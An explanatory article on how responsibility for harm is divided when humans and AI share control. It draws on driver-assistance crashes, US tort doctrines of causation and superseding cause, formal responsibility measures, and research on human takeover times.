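# Responsibility for harm when humans and AI share control

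## What is shared control, and what does it mean to be responsible within it?

In shared control, a human and an AI system can each affect the same action, at the same time or in turn. The most familiar examples are cars in which software steers and brakes while a person watches, or a person drives while software monitors for mistakes and can correct them. When shared control leads to harm, a human decision and a machine decision have usually both contributed, and courts and the public have to decide how much of the harm to attribute to each.

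A crash in San Antonio, Texas, is a typical case. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling along Interstate 10 at about 75 mph under BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system, which steers, holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered to avoid it, and the Honda's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the last half-minute in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. The car warned him to look up 29 seconds before impact and again 8 seconds before. His final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds. The Honda had been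 in clear view for about twelve seconds, and another motorist had swerved round it shortly before.

Ford designed its adaptive cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford chose this because the sensors can mistake signs and bridge supports for stopped cars, and braking suddenly for an obstacle that isn't there endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on but did not detect the Honda. A camera tracked the driver's eyes, but any forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset its five-second distraction timer, so the car gave no warning in the last five seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a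 contributing factor, along with the Honda's position in the lane. The Honda's driver was drunk, which may explain that position.

### Four arrangements

BlueCruise belongs to what may be called the Autopilot type, after Tesla's system. The machine is the primary controller, which performs the task, and the human is the secondary controller, who monitors it and may intervene. Awad, Levine and six co-authors drew this distinction for cars in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020). The human who supervises, approves or can override an AI system, in a car or elsewhere, is its overseer. The developer is the company that designs and supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a taxi firm.

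With Toyota's Guardian, the human drives and the software steps in when it predicts a collision. In *Toyota Research Institute Bets Big in Vegas on Toyota Guardian Autonomy* (2019), Toyota described the project as a "near-seamless blend" of human and machine input, with no on-off switch between them. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes a demonstration in which Guardian detected an inattentive driver, took over the car and later offered control back. Cars on sale have milder features of this kind, such as automatic emergency braking. *Introducing Toyota Safety Sense 4* (Toyota, 2026) lists another, which gently brakes or steers to help keep a distance from the vehicle ahead.

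Real cars combine these arrangements. In San Antonio, the driver was supposed to monitor BlueCruise, the emergency braking system was a backup to both, and a camera monitored the driver. Human and machine can also control the car at the same time. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reviews a system that lets the driver nudge the car through an awkward spot while the software keeps driving. If a car steered jointly in this way hits a cyclist, it may be impossible to tell whose decision came second, or whether there were two separate decisions.

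Outside cars, the machine often only advises and the human decides. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a lawyer files a brief that relies on a chatbot's research. Awad and Levine note that American judges frequently consult actuarial risk tables when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. These tools cannot treat a patient or sign an order, so they can cause harm only through a human decision. How much of a choice the human has depends on whether they have the time and knowledge to check the advice.

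An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks, such as booking a trip or changing a company's database, while a human sets the goal or approves particular steps. The machine is again the primary controller, but while a driver can in principle see everything the car is about to hit, an agent's user may see only three requests for approval out of several hundred actions. The harm may also start with the user's own instruction, if it was vague or left out an important limit.

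For cars, though not for advisers or agents, there is a standard vocabulary for who must pay attention. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and three of the levels matter here. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout that reproduces the SAE chart, gives the human's duty at each:

- Level 2, which includes BlueCruise: the human must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.
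- Level 3: the system drives under limited conditions, and the human must take over when it requests this.
- Level 4: the system drives under limited conditions and never requires the human to take over.

The human must watch the road at level 2, must stay available at level 3, and is a passenger at level 4. Driverless taxis are the usual example of level 4, and they are spreading. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that a fully driverless service had recently launched on the Las Vegas Strip and that fleets were growing on three continents. General Motors plans to offer private buyers an "eyes-off" system, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Guardian-type interventions have no level because the scale covers only systems that perform part of the driving continuously.

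The levels record what designers expect of people, which may be far from what people do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver. So the human at level 2 "is driving" even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, while under Awad and Levine's classification the machine in that car is the primary driver. Both descriptions are accurate, since SAE's assigns a duty and Awad and Levine's identifies who is moving the car. In a lawsuit, the manufacturer will tend to prefer SAE's description, and the victim's lawyers will tend to prefer Awad and Levine's.

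### Missed and bad interventions

Two sequences of decisions recur in this subject. In a missed intervention, the primary controller errs and the secondary controller fails to correct the error. In a bad intervention, the primary controller acts correctly and the secondary controller wrongly overrides it. Awad and Levine built their experiments on blame around these two sequences, using scenarios in which a car kills a pedestrian.

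| Sequence | Type | Primary controller | Secondary controller | Who erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed intervention | Autopilot | Car stays on course towards the pedestrian | Driver does not swerve | Both |
| Missed intervention | Guardian | Driver stays on course towards the pedestrian | Car does not swerve | Both |
| Bad intervention | Autopilot | Car stays on a safe course | Driver steers into the pedestrian | Driver only |
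| Bad intervention | Guardian | Driver stays on a safe course | Car steers into the pedestrian | Car only |

The same pattern applies loosely to advice. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from software is like the driver in a missed intervention, and a doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis is like the driver in a bad intervention.

San Antonio was a missed intervention of the Autopilot type, and it shows two ways the table simplifies. An experimenter can stipulate that the car "erred", but Ford's cruise control worked as its engineers intended when it did not respond to a stationary object at 75 mph. The NTSB judged that the collision avoidance systems of the time probably couldn't have handled the circumstances either. Any error on the machine's side may lie in what people at Ford decided years earlier about what the system should do and at what speeds drivers could use it. The table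 also leaves out everyone besides the driver and the car. When a Tesla ran under a truck's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB found that the truck driver had failed to give way, that the Tesla's driver had relied too much on the automation, and that Tesla's design had contributed.

### Cause, blame and liability

"Responsible" has three meanings that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech. A party is causally responsible if its act or omission helped cause the harm. It is morally to blame if it deserves criticism or punishment for its part in the harm. It is legally liable if a court can order it to pay damages or, in a criminal case, punish it.

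Things often cause harm without being morally to blame for it. Awad and Levine give the example of a forest fire, which we may call "to blame" for driving people from their homes without thinking that anyone should be punished. When people blame a car, they may likewise mean only that it caused the harm, or they may have its manufacturer in mind. People can also be blamed for harm when they had no control. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 2,668 participants, that compared occupants of driverless cars with passengers in an ordinary taxi after identical injuries to a pedestrian. None of the occupants was driving, but participants held those in the driverless cars more responsible, apparently because participants expected them to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car.

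The NTSB investigated the San Antonio crash to determine its probable cause and prevent further accidents. The agency's rules exclude any finding of fault or legal liability, and federal law bars parties to a civil suit for damages from using any part of its report. A jury hearing a claim over the crash would therefore have to make its own assessment of the driver's conduct and Ford's design, and it could divide responsibility quite differently. Criminal liability is narrower still. Eight days after San Antonio, another Ford on BlueCruise killed two people in Philadelphia. The NTSB listed Ford's poor integration of its speed controls among the contributing factors, but the criminal case that Newsday reported as pending in March 2026 was against the driver, whom prosecutors had charged with homicide while driving under the influence.

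### The terms of tort law

Civil claims after an accident mostly fall under tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. In the United States, tort law varies by state. An AI system cannot be a defendant because it has no legal personality and owns nothing, so a developer, a deployer or some other person has to pay "the machine's share" of a loss.

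Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused actual damage. The standard is objective, so courts compare the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, even if the defendant thought the conduct was safe. A driver who studies a navigation screen at 75 mph would probably be negligent. Companies can be negligent too, for instance by releasing a system after too little testing or by ignoring reports that customers misuse it.

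Under strict liability, the claimant must show that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm but does not have to prove carelessness. Taking every precaution is no defence. The traditional examples are blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. A related rule, vicarious liability, makes employers pay for their employees' negligence at work even when the employer did nothing wrong, so a hospital may have to pay for an employed doctor's careless use of an AI adviser.

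Claims against manufacturers usually depend on a product defect. American courts recognise manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its intended design; design defects, where the whole line is unreasonably dangerous; and failures to warn. Liability for manufacturing defects is strict. For design and warnings, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, which comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. In the San Antonio case, a claimant might argue that the timer was badly designed because a 0.2-second glance could reset it. A claimant might also argue that the owner's manual gave too little warning. It said that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not specifically state that above 65 mph the car would not slow for stationary vehicles. The argument about the manual is weaker, because the NTSB found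 evidence that this driver understood the system and its limits.

Compensatory damages cover the claimant's losses, including medical bills, lost earnings, pain, and, if the victim died, some of the family's losses. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant and deter others. Courts reserve them for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a known danger. In 2025, a Miami jury awarded both kinds against Tesla in the Benavides case. The distinction matters to developers because they can estimate compensatory damages from their accident rate and build them into their prices, but punitive damages are much harder to predict.

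Liability thus serves two purposes. The first is to compensate victims after an accident, and for that a defendant's ability to pay matters most. If a driver's insurance falls far short of the cost of a death, the family gets little, even if the driver was clearly at fault. The second is to give people a reason to take care before any accident, so what matters most is who could have prevented the harm, and how easily. Holding only the San Antonio driver liable would give Ford little reason to redesign its timer, while drivers would have little reason to watch the road if Ford alone had to pay.

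Awad and Levine use the history of car design to illustrate how the assignment of blame affects developers. Before the 1960s, manufacturers largely escaped liability when occupants were hurt in a crash because drivers were blamed, and by their account companies built cars that protected occupants only after legislation made them. A manufacturer that cannot estimate its future liability will also charge more for automated cars, which slows their adoption. Overseers, too, respond to where they expect blame to fall, and not always by taking more care. Awad and Levine suggest that drivers may learn to leave a machine's mistake uncorrected so that the machine is blamed, and they report a suspicion that some judges already rely on risk tables for a similar reason.

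## When a human and a machine err one after the other, which error does the law treat as the cause?

Courts usually treat both errors as causes. A claimant in a negligence case must prove that the defendant's conduct contributed to the harm, which is a question of fact. The claimant must also persuade the court that the defendant should answer for that harm, which is a question of policy. Lawyers often put both questions under one label, such as "proximate cause" or "legal cause". The tort scholar Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, blames this habit for much of the confusion in the case law.

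### The but-for test

Courts begin with the but-for test, under which an act or omission is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose a car on driver assistance heads for a pedestrian, and neither the software nor the driver brakes. The pedestrian would have lived if either had braked, so each omission is a but-for cause, whichever came last. Neither party can get out of the case at this stage by blaming the other. The test does not divide responsibility between them, but a jury may later divide the loss by percentages of fault.

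When a bad intervention causes harm, usually only the party that intervened has done wrong. If the driver steers off a safe course and into the pedestrian, the software has made no error that could have caused her death. Wright stresses that the causal question concerns the wrongful aspect of a defendant's conduct, not the conduct as a whole. The question is therefore whether the pedestrian would have lived if the manufacturer had built the car with reasonable care, not whether she would have lived if it had never built the car.

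The cause can be hard to identify when the alleged defect lies in how the car supervises its driver, because the answer then depends on what the driver would have done. Wright (2025), in *Rethinking the Saunders braking case*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, analyzed the Florida crash that led to the Benavides verdict. The driver had bent down to find a dropped phone and missed both a stop sign and the end of the road. His inattention was a but-for cause if he could have stopped in time by watching the road. Tesla's failure to make the car stop for an obstruction was also a but-for cause. But Tesla's failure to make him keep his eyes on the road was a but-for cause only if he would then have noticed the danger and braked in time.

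A claimant who blamed Ford's distraction timer for the San Antonio crash would likewise have to show that a warning in the last five seconds would have made the driver see the Honda and react. Ford could reply that two earlier warnings had not kept the driver's eyes on the road, and the claimant could respond that another motorist had seen the Honda in time. A jury would have to decide which account is more probable.

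### When neither error made the difference alone

The but-for test fails when each of two errors would have been enough to cause the harm by itself. Suppose a remote operator supervises a fleet of delivery robots and learns of trouble only through their alerts. The operator has muted all alerts. A software fault then stops one robot from sending an alert as it is about to roll into traffic, and the robot hits a cyclist. The collision would still have happened without the software fault, because the operator would have missed the alert, and it would still have happened without the muting, because the robot sent no alert. Neither error passes the but-for test, yet the cyclist would be unhurt if the robot had sent an alert and the operator had noticed it and stopped the robot.

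When a car's alarm fails and its driver is inattentive, usually only the developer's error fails the but-for test. The driver could have seen the road without an alarm, so the inattention is still a but-for cause of the crash. The failed alarm is not, if this driver would have ignored it anyway. The developer therefore benefits from proving that the driver would have ignored a working alarm. Courts in some US states counter this by presuming that people would have heeded a proper warning, which leaves the manufacturer to prove otherwise. Records of how the user responded to the system's earlier warnings may provide that proof or refute the manufacturer's claim.

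American courts first faced the general problem in cases about fires. In Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway (1927), two fires merged and burned down the claimant's property, and either would have done so alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire was a cause. Courts avoided that result by asking whether the defendant's fire was a "substantial factor" in the loss. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, allows a jury to find that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor when two forces are "actively operating" and each is sufficient to bring about the harm.

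A missing alert and an inattentive operator are not active forces, so that wording does not cover the robot. Some courts have still used the phrase for omissions. In Cipollone v. Liggett Group (1990), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to find that a cigarette company's failure to warn was a substantial factor in a smoker's injury. Wright objects that the phrase gives jurors no way to decide what counts as substantial, which encourages them to mix the facts with their opinions about who ought to pay. The Restatement does list some considerations, including three that could help a developer's defense: how much time has passed, how many other factors contributed, and whether the defendant set a force in motion or merely created a situation that was harmless until someone else acted.

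Wright's alternative, developed from work by the legal philosophers Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the harm, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. In the example of the fires, the first fire, dry timber, oxygen and other conditions were together enough to burn the house, without counting the second fire. Without the first fire, the rest of that set would not have been enough, so the first fire was a cause. The same reasoning shows that the second fire was a cause too.

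The NESS test also works for contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. In Warren v. Parkhurst (1904), twenty-six mills polluted a creek, and no single mill discharged enough to do any damage. But each discharge was a necessary part of some combination that was enough to cause the damage. When only one sufficient set exists, as in the plain missed intervention, the test gives the same result as the but-for test.

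For the silent robot, the software fault and the muting both seem to be causes, like the two fires, unless one forestalled the effect of the other. The NESS test excludes a forestalled condition, such as a fire that arrives after the house has already burned down. Tort scholars usually use a case about brakes to discuss whether one omission can forestall another in this way.

### The brakes in Saunders

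In the common textbook version of the case, a company hired out a car with defective brakes, and the driver struck a pedestrian without ever trying to brake. The company was not liable, because the driver would have struck the pedestrian even if the brakes had worked.

Sayre (1928), writing for the Supreme Court of Alabama in *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams*, said that a hire company owes people in the street a duty to inspect its cars with reasonable care. He called a car with bad brakes on a public road a "dire menace" to everyone near it. The evidence conflicted hopelessly on whether this car's brakes were defective, and there was also evidence that the driver had crossed a busy junction at speed without trying to brake. The court sent the case back because the trial judge had refused two instructions to which the company was entitled if the jury believed that evidence. It did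 not clear the company of liability, but it plainly regarded the driver's failure to try the brakes as a possible answer to the claim.

In 2001 Wright accepted the textbook version and grouped the case with similar ones. A hotel had no fire escape, but the guest who died had never looked for one. A motorist did not signal, but the other driver was not looking. A manufacturer supplied poor instructions with a fireplace, but the carpenter who installed it had not read them. In each case the court held that the missing safeguard was not a cause because nobody had tried to use it.

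Wright reasoned that a safeguard works through a sequence of steps. The condition of the brakes can matter only after the driver presses the pedal, so if the driver never presses it, that omission is the only cause. He contrasted this with an example from Hart and Honoré in which two people must each turn off a switch to prevent a fire, and neither does. The switches work independently of each other, so both omissions are causes.

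In his 2025 message, Wright admitted that he and others had misdescribed the case. He also gave the opposite answer to the hypothetical, writing that if the brakes were defective, the defect was a cause of the injury and the driver's failure to brake was not. He reasoned that the defect had already made braking impossible: "You cannot cause the failure of an already failed causal process."

So Wright's 2001 account depends on which step comes first when the safeguard operates, and his 2025 account on which failure first became irreversible. For brakes, the two accounts point to different parties. They may also differ for the robot, but with the positions reversed. The machine has to send an alert before anyone can notice it, so on the 2001 reasoning the software fault looks like the cause. On the 2025 reasoning, the answer depends on whether the muting or the software fault became irreversible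 first, and the operator could presumably have switched the alerts back on at any time until the robot needed help.

The legal scholar David Fischer, whom Wright was answering in 2001, had argued that no factual test can settle cases of two omissions and that courts decide them on policy grounds. Wright, the NESS test's leading defender, has now reached opposite conclusions about the same brakes case, which supports Fischer's position fairly well. In the silent robot case, a court would probably be reluctant to let two careless parties use each other's carelessness as a defence against an injured cyclist.

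### Foreseeability and superseding cause

Even a proven cause may be too remote for liability. Almost every accident has but-for causes stretching back indefinitely, and courts use the doctrine of proximate cause to limit how far back liability reaches. The name is misleading, because a proximate cause need not be the nearest in time or space. Wright cites a study of jury instructions in which almost a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood the phrase, some taking it to mean an "approximate cause" or an estimate. Under the doctrine, a defendant is liable for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. If a company releases braking software that fails to recognise pedestrians, an injured pedestrian is the kind of harm one would expect. If a car with that software breaks down and lightning strikes its owner while they wait for a tow truck, the owner has no claim against the company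 for that injury.

A superseding cause is a later act that ends an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility. Developers have an interest in this doctrine because a human overseer's failure to intervene comes after the machine's error and often looks like the more immediate cause. But courts rarely treat a later act as superseding if it was foreseeable, especially if the risk of that act is what made the earlier conduct careless. If a plaintiff claims that a driver assistance system lulls people into looking away, a driver's looking away is unlikely to count as superseding, because it is the danger the plaintiff alleges. A manufacturer that installs a camera to detect inattentive drivers would also struggle to argue that it did not expect inattention.

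Under a Restatement (Second) rule that fits missed interventions even more closely, a third person's failure to prevent a harm threatened by the defendant's negligence does not ordinarily relieve the defendant of liability. The exception is when the duty to prevent the harm has shifted entirely to the third person, through the passage of time or otherwise. Manufacturers could argue that level 2 driving falls within this exception, since the SAE definition and the owner's manual both require the driver to supervise constantly. But a sentence in a manual is weak evidence that the entire duty has shifted if the manufacturer still controls the software and knows that many drivers do not supervise as instructed.

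A claim against the supplier is more likely to fail if the overseer knew about the specific fault. In *West v. Wall* (1935), an Arkansas case, a prospective buyer took a dealer's truck for a demonstration and had a collision while driving it at over 40 mph, although he knew that its brakes were defective. The court held that his negligence was the proximate cause and that the dealer's was only a "remote cause", even though the dealer could be charged with knowing the danger. A hospital that kept using a diagnostic tool after learning that it misread a certain type of scan would be in a similar position to the driver. Merely knowing that automation can fail would not put an overseer in that position, since people know that about every machine they use.

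A modern court would probably not follow *West v. Wall* on its facts. The dealer had let a dangerous truck onto the road, and it was foreseeable that someone would drive it too fast. The decision comes from a time when judges were more inclined to look for a single wrongdoer, and another legal doctrine of the period also tended to place responsibility on one party.

### Last clear chance

Under the old common law, a claimant whose own carelessness had contributed to an accident recovered nothing. Courts softened this rule with the doctrine of last clear chance, which began with the English case Davies v. Mann (1842). A man had tied his donkey's front feet together and left it on a public road, where a wagon ran it down. He had been careless, but he recovered in full because the wagon's driver could still have avoided the animal. American courts adopted the principle that a careless claimant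 could win if the defendant had the last clear chance to prevent the harm.

These rules put the whole loss on one party, usually the last to act. An inattentive driver hurt in an Autopilot-type crash would get nothing from the manufacturer. The driver's own negligence would bar the claim, and the exception would not help because the driver had the last chance to avoid the crash. In a Guardian-type car, where the software has the last chance to correct the human, an injured driver might recover everything. Strictly, the doctrine applied only between a careless claimant and a defendant. When an injured bystander sued, courts could reach much the same outcome by calling the last wrongdoer's negligence the sole proximate cause.

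Under comparative fault, a jury can reduce a careless claimant's damages in proportion to fault, so courts no longer need the last clear chance doctrine to save such claimants from losing everything. The California Supreme Court abandoned both the complete bar and last clear chance in Li v. Yellow Cab Co. (1975), and most American states have made the same change. Alabama, where Saunders was decided, is one of the few that still bar a careless claimant completely.

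The change matters for shared control because engineers decide who acts last. A developer that gives the human a final override also gives them the last clear chance to avoid any accident the override could have prevented. If the law charged the whole loss to the last actor, the developer could choose who pays when designing the system.

### Does an override break the chain? The Katy crash

In a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, the driver overrode the machine, unlike the overseers in the earlier cases, who did nothing. According to the NTSB's preliminary report of 15 July, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he was in a Tesla Model 3 on a residential street with a 30 mph limit. He had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla classes as a level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car went straight on where the street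 ended and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. Early news coverage often called the system "Autopilot", which is a different Tesla product.

The driver says that he did not do this deliberately. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) summarises the court records. He told investigators that the car was driving itself and that he "passed out". Tests found no alcohol or street drugs and no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. Crash data showed that the pedal was fully down within six seconds and that nobody touched the brake. Investigators found no mechanical fault, but they did find searches on his phone for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid". A criminal court has yet to test these allegations.

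Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July (ABC News, *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman*, 2026). The woman's family had by then sued him and Tesla for negligence, seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages. Stan (2026), in *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*, describes their argument as the one that succeeded against Tesla in Florida. When the NTSB issued its preliminary report, it had not determined the probable cause, and the federal road safety regulator had opened its own inquiry.

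Whether the override broke the chain of causation depends on what Tesla is accused of doing wrong. If the claim is that the software drove badly, the override had little to interrupt, because the evidence released by July shows no software error before the driver pressed the pedal. ABC7 Chicago also reports that he had used the system on several deliveries before the crash without any problems. On that view, the driver's bad intervention was the only wrongful cause of the Katy crash.

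The family could instead argue that the override itself was defective, because a car with cameras and a map should not let someone's foot on the pedal accelerate it to 73 mph towards a house. If that is a design defect, pressing the pedal cannot be a superseding cause, because the design should have guarded against it. Wright reasoned this way about the Florida crash, counting Tesla's decision to let the accelerator override automatic braking as part of its negligence. The family would still have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Drivers sometimes need full power to get out of danger, and a car that does not respond to the pedal could leave someone stranded in front of a lorry.

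The driver's state of mind also matters. If he floored the pedal on purpose because he found the software too slow, his conduct was far worse than inattention, and courts more readily treat reckless acts as superseding causes. If he was unconscious, he made no decision, and many states excuse a driver whose sudden loss of consciousness was unforeseeable. He might then not be liable in negligence, which would leave only the design claim. The family would have to satisfy the but-for test again. A camera that detected an unconscious driver would have saved nobody unless Tesla had also programmed the car to ignore his foot on the accelerator within about six seconds.

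### Can responsibility be calculated?

Causation in law is mostly a yes-or-no matter, and computer scientists have proposed ways to turn it into a number. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern published the best-known measure in 2004. A party that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of zero. For any other party the degree is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party alone. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each vote for the winner was decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has a degree of 1. If the winner takes all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive. Then k is 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

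In the missed intervention, the pedestrian would have lived if either the software or the driver had braked. Nothing else has to change for the outcome to depend on the driver, so k is 0 and the driver's degree is 1/(1+0) = 1. The software's degree is 1 for the same reason. With the silent robot, the operator's muting made no difference while the software fault was present. If that one fault were corrected, the outcome would depend on the muting, so k is 1 and the operator's degree is 1/(1+1) = 1/2. The same calculation gives the robot 1/2. The degrees in the missed intervention add up to 2, so they are not shares of a loss. They also depend on an earlier decision about what counts as a cause. If one omission forestalled the other, as Wright argued about the brakes, the forestalled omission has a degree of zero.

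*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a newer, stricter definition for decisions that several agents make in a fixed order, each knowing what the earlier ones did. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action available that would have guaranteed prevention, whatever the others did. For example, in some states a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and then the governor both agree. If both refuse, neither is responsible for the execution, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. The board could not have guaranteed clemency because the governor might still have refused, and the governor could not have granted it because the board had already refused.

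They do not discuss human overseers, but it is easy to apply the definition to one. Let the machine act first, and give the overseer an override that always works. The possible outcomes are then as follows:

| | Overseer leaves the machine alone | Overseer takes over and acts safely | Overseer takes over and errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine acts safely | No harm | No harm | Harm |
| Machine errs | Harm | No harm | Harm |

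The overseer can always guarantee safety by taking over and acting safely, but the machine cannot, because even if it acts safely, the overseer may take over and cause harm. The overseer alone is therefore responsible for any harm, whether they failed to intervene or intervened badly. This is a mathematical version of the last clear chance doctrine, and it would benefit the manufacturer of a level 2 car by placing all responsibility on the driver.

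The result depends on the overseer's power to make things worse. Suppose the overseer has only a stop button, which always brings the machine safely to rest. The right-hand column disappears, and the machine can now guarantee safety by acting safely. Both are then responsible for a missed intervention, but nobody is responsible in the case of the silent robot. A working alert would not have guaranteed safety, because the operator might have ignored it, and once the alert had failed, the operator could do nothing. This case has the same structure as the clemency example.

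Some measures of causal responsibility divide it into shares. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) adds the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, to the NESS test. In its example, two automated cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have had a 0.2 probability of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 probability. For each car, the formula calculates how much its failure to brake raised the chance of a crash if the other car brakes and if the other car does not, then averages the two results.

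If the second car brakes, the first car's failure to brake raises the chance of a crash from 0.12 (both try to stop and both fail) to 0.6. If the second car does not brake, it raises the chance from 0.2 to 1. These increases of 0.48 and 0.8 average 0.64. The same steps give the second car 0.24. The two figures add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because a risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both cars had braked. The first car bears more responsibility because its better grip made it more able to prevent the crash.

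When every attempt to prevent harm is certain to work, this method divides responsibility equally in both of the recurring examples. The various tests compare as follows, with the overseer holding a full override in the missed intervention:

| Test or measure | Missed intervention: either party could have prevented the harm | Silent robot: each error was enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both are causes | Neither is a cause |
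| NESS test | Both are causes | Both are causes, unless one error forestalled the other |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Jiang and Naumov | Overseer only | Nobody |
| Mu and Najib | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Courts are unlikely to use any of these numbers to divide damages, because the numbers measure what a party could have done, not what it should have done. Jiang and Naumov illustrate their definition with a true story. The uncle of one of them braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind and broke his neck. Under the definition, the uncle is responsible for the collision because he could have prevented it by driving on. The lorry's driver is not responsible because the lorry was by then too heavy to stop in time, but a court would want to know why it was following so closely.

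The developer's fault presents the same difficulty, because the developer made its careless decisions about sensors, speed limits and timers long before the point where these models begin. Jiang and Naumov say in a footnote that, for now, artificial agents' responsibility should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. But under Jiang and Naumov's definition, the machine has no responsibility to pass on if the human has a full override.

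Ability is the other large omission. In Jiang and Naumov's model, an overseer who knows what the machine has done and has an effective override can always use it. The driver has the same "strategy" with half a second to react as with ten seconds, and whether fresh or bored after three hours of watching software drive without incident. Mu and Najib do represent ability, as a probability of success, but say they are not formalising moral responsibility.

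Under their formula, a party's score can depend heavily on its ability to avoid the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that neither a car's software nor its supervising driver brakes for a pedestrian. The software would have avoided the pedestrian 95% of the time if it had tried to brake, and the driver would have managed it 30% of the time. The software then scores 0.81 and the driver 0.16. If the driver had no realistic chance of reacting in time, the driver scores zero.

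## What can fairly be demanded of a human overseer?

Negligence law requires of people only what a reasonable person could have done, so an overseer who could not have prevented a harm was not careless. Most cases are less clear. The driver of a level 2 car, for example, can nearly always look at the road and often has time to brake, but people are bad at watching a machine that seldom needs help, as the driver has a duty to do.

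### Reasonable care when the task is watching

Courts make little allowance for a defendant's weaknesses. In Nettleship v. Weston (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. Professionals have to match competent members of their profession, so a doctor who uses diagnostic software must use it as a competent doctor would. Brief lapses are no excuse either. A driver who hits a pedestrian while looking away for two seconds may well be negligent, even though every driver sometimes looks away for that long.

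Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, asks how courts should apply this standard to cars that hand control back to the driver when the software runs into trouble. They could require drivers of such cars to be exceptionally attentive, with a precedent in the old rule that railways and other carriers owed their passengers the "highest degree of care practicable". Or they could decide that a reasonable person need not do what psychologists have shown the average person cannot do. Selbst thinks either reading is defensible, but the first would lead fewer people to use the technology and the second would leave more victims without compensation.

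He also explains why the law's usual strictness about lapses may not suit automation. Punishing unavoidable lapses is tolerable while they rarely cause accidents. But if a car requires more sustained attention than most people can give, such lapses may become the main cause of accidents, and the driver is then in effect strictly liable.

American courts sometimes decide what care is reasonable with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. A precaution is required if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to a doctor whose software finds tumours from patterns that no human eye can see. The doctor cannot verify the output by eye, so B is effectively infinite and failing to verify is not negligent. A driver's burden is finite but hard to estimate,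 because it consists of watching the road for hours while the car is driving itself well.

### How well people watch and take over

The most thorough review of takeover times is still Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies. On average, drivers needed about 2.7 seconds to take over from the automation, during which a car at 75 mph covers about 90 metres. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking at something other than the road, and faster if they had already practised a takeover.

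Those figures probably understate how long drivers need. Most of the experiments used simulators, and in many of them an alarm told the driver to act. When a driver fails to intervene, there may have been no alarm, so the driver first had to notice that the car was making a mistake. Drivers also need time to regain steady control after taking the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over.

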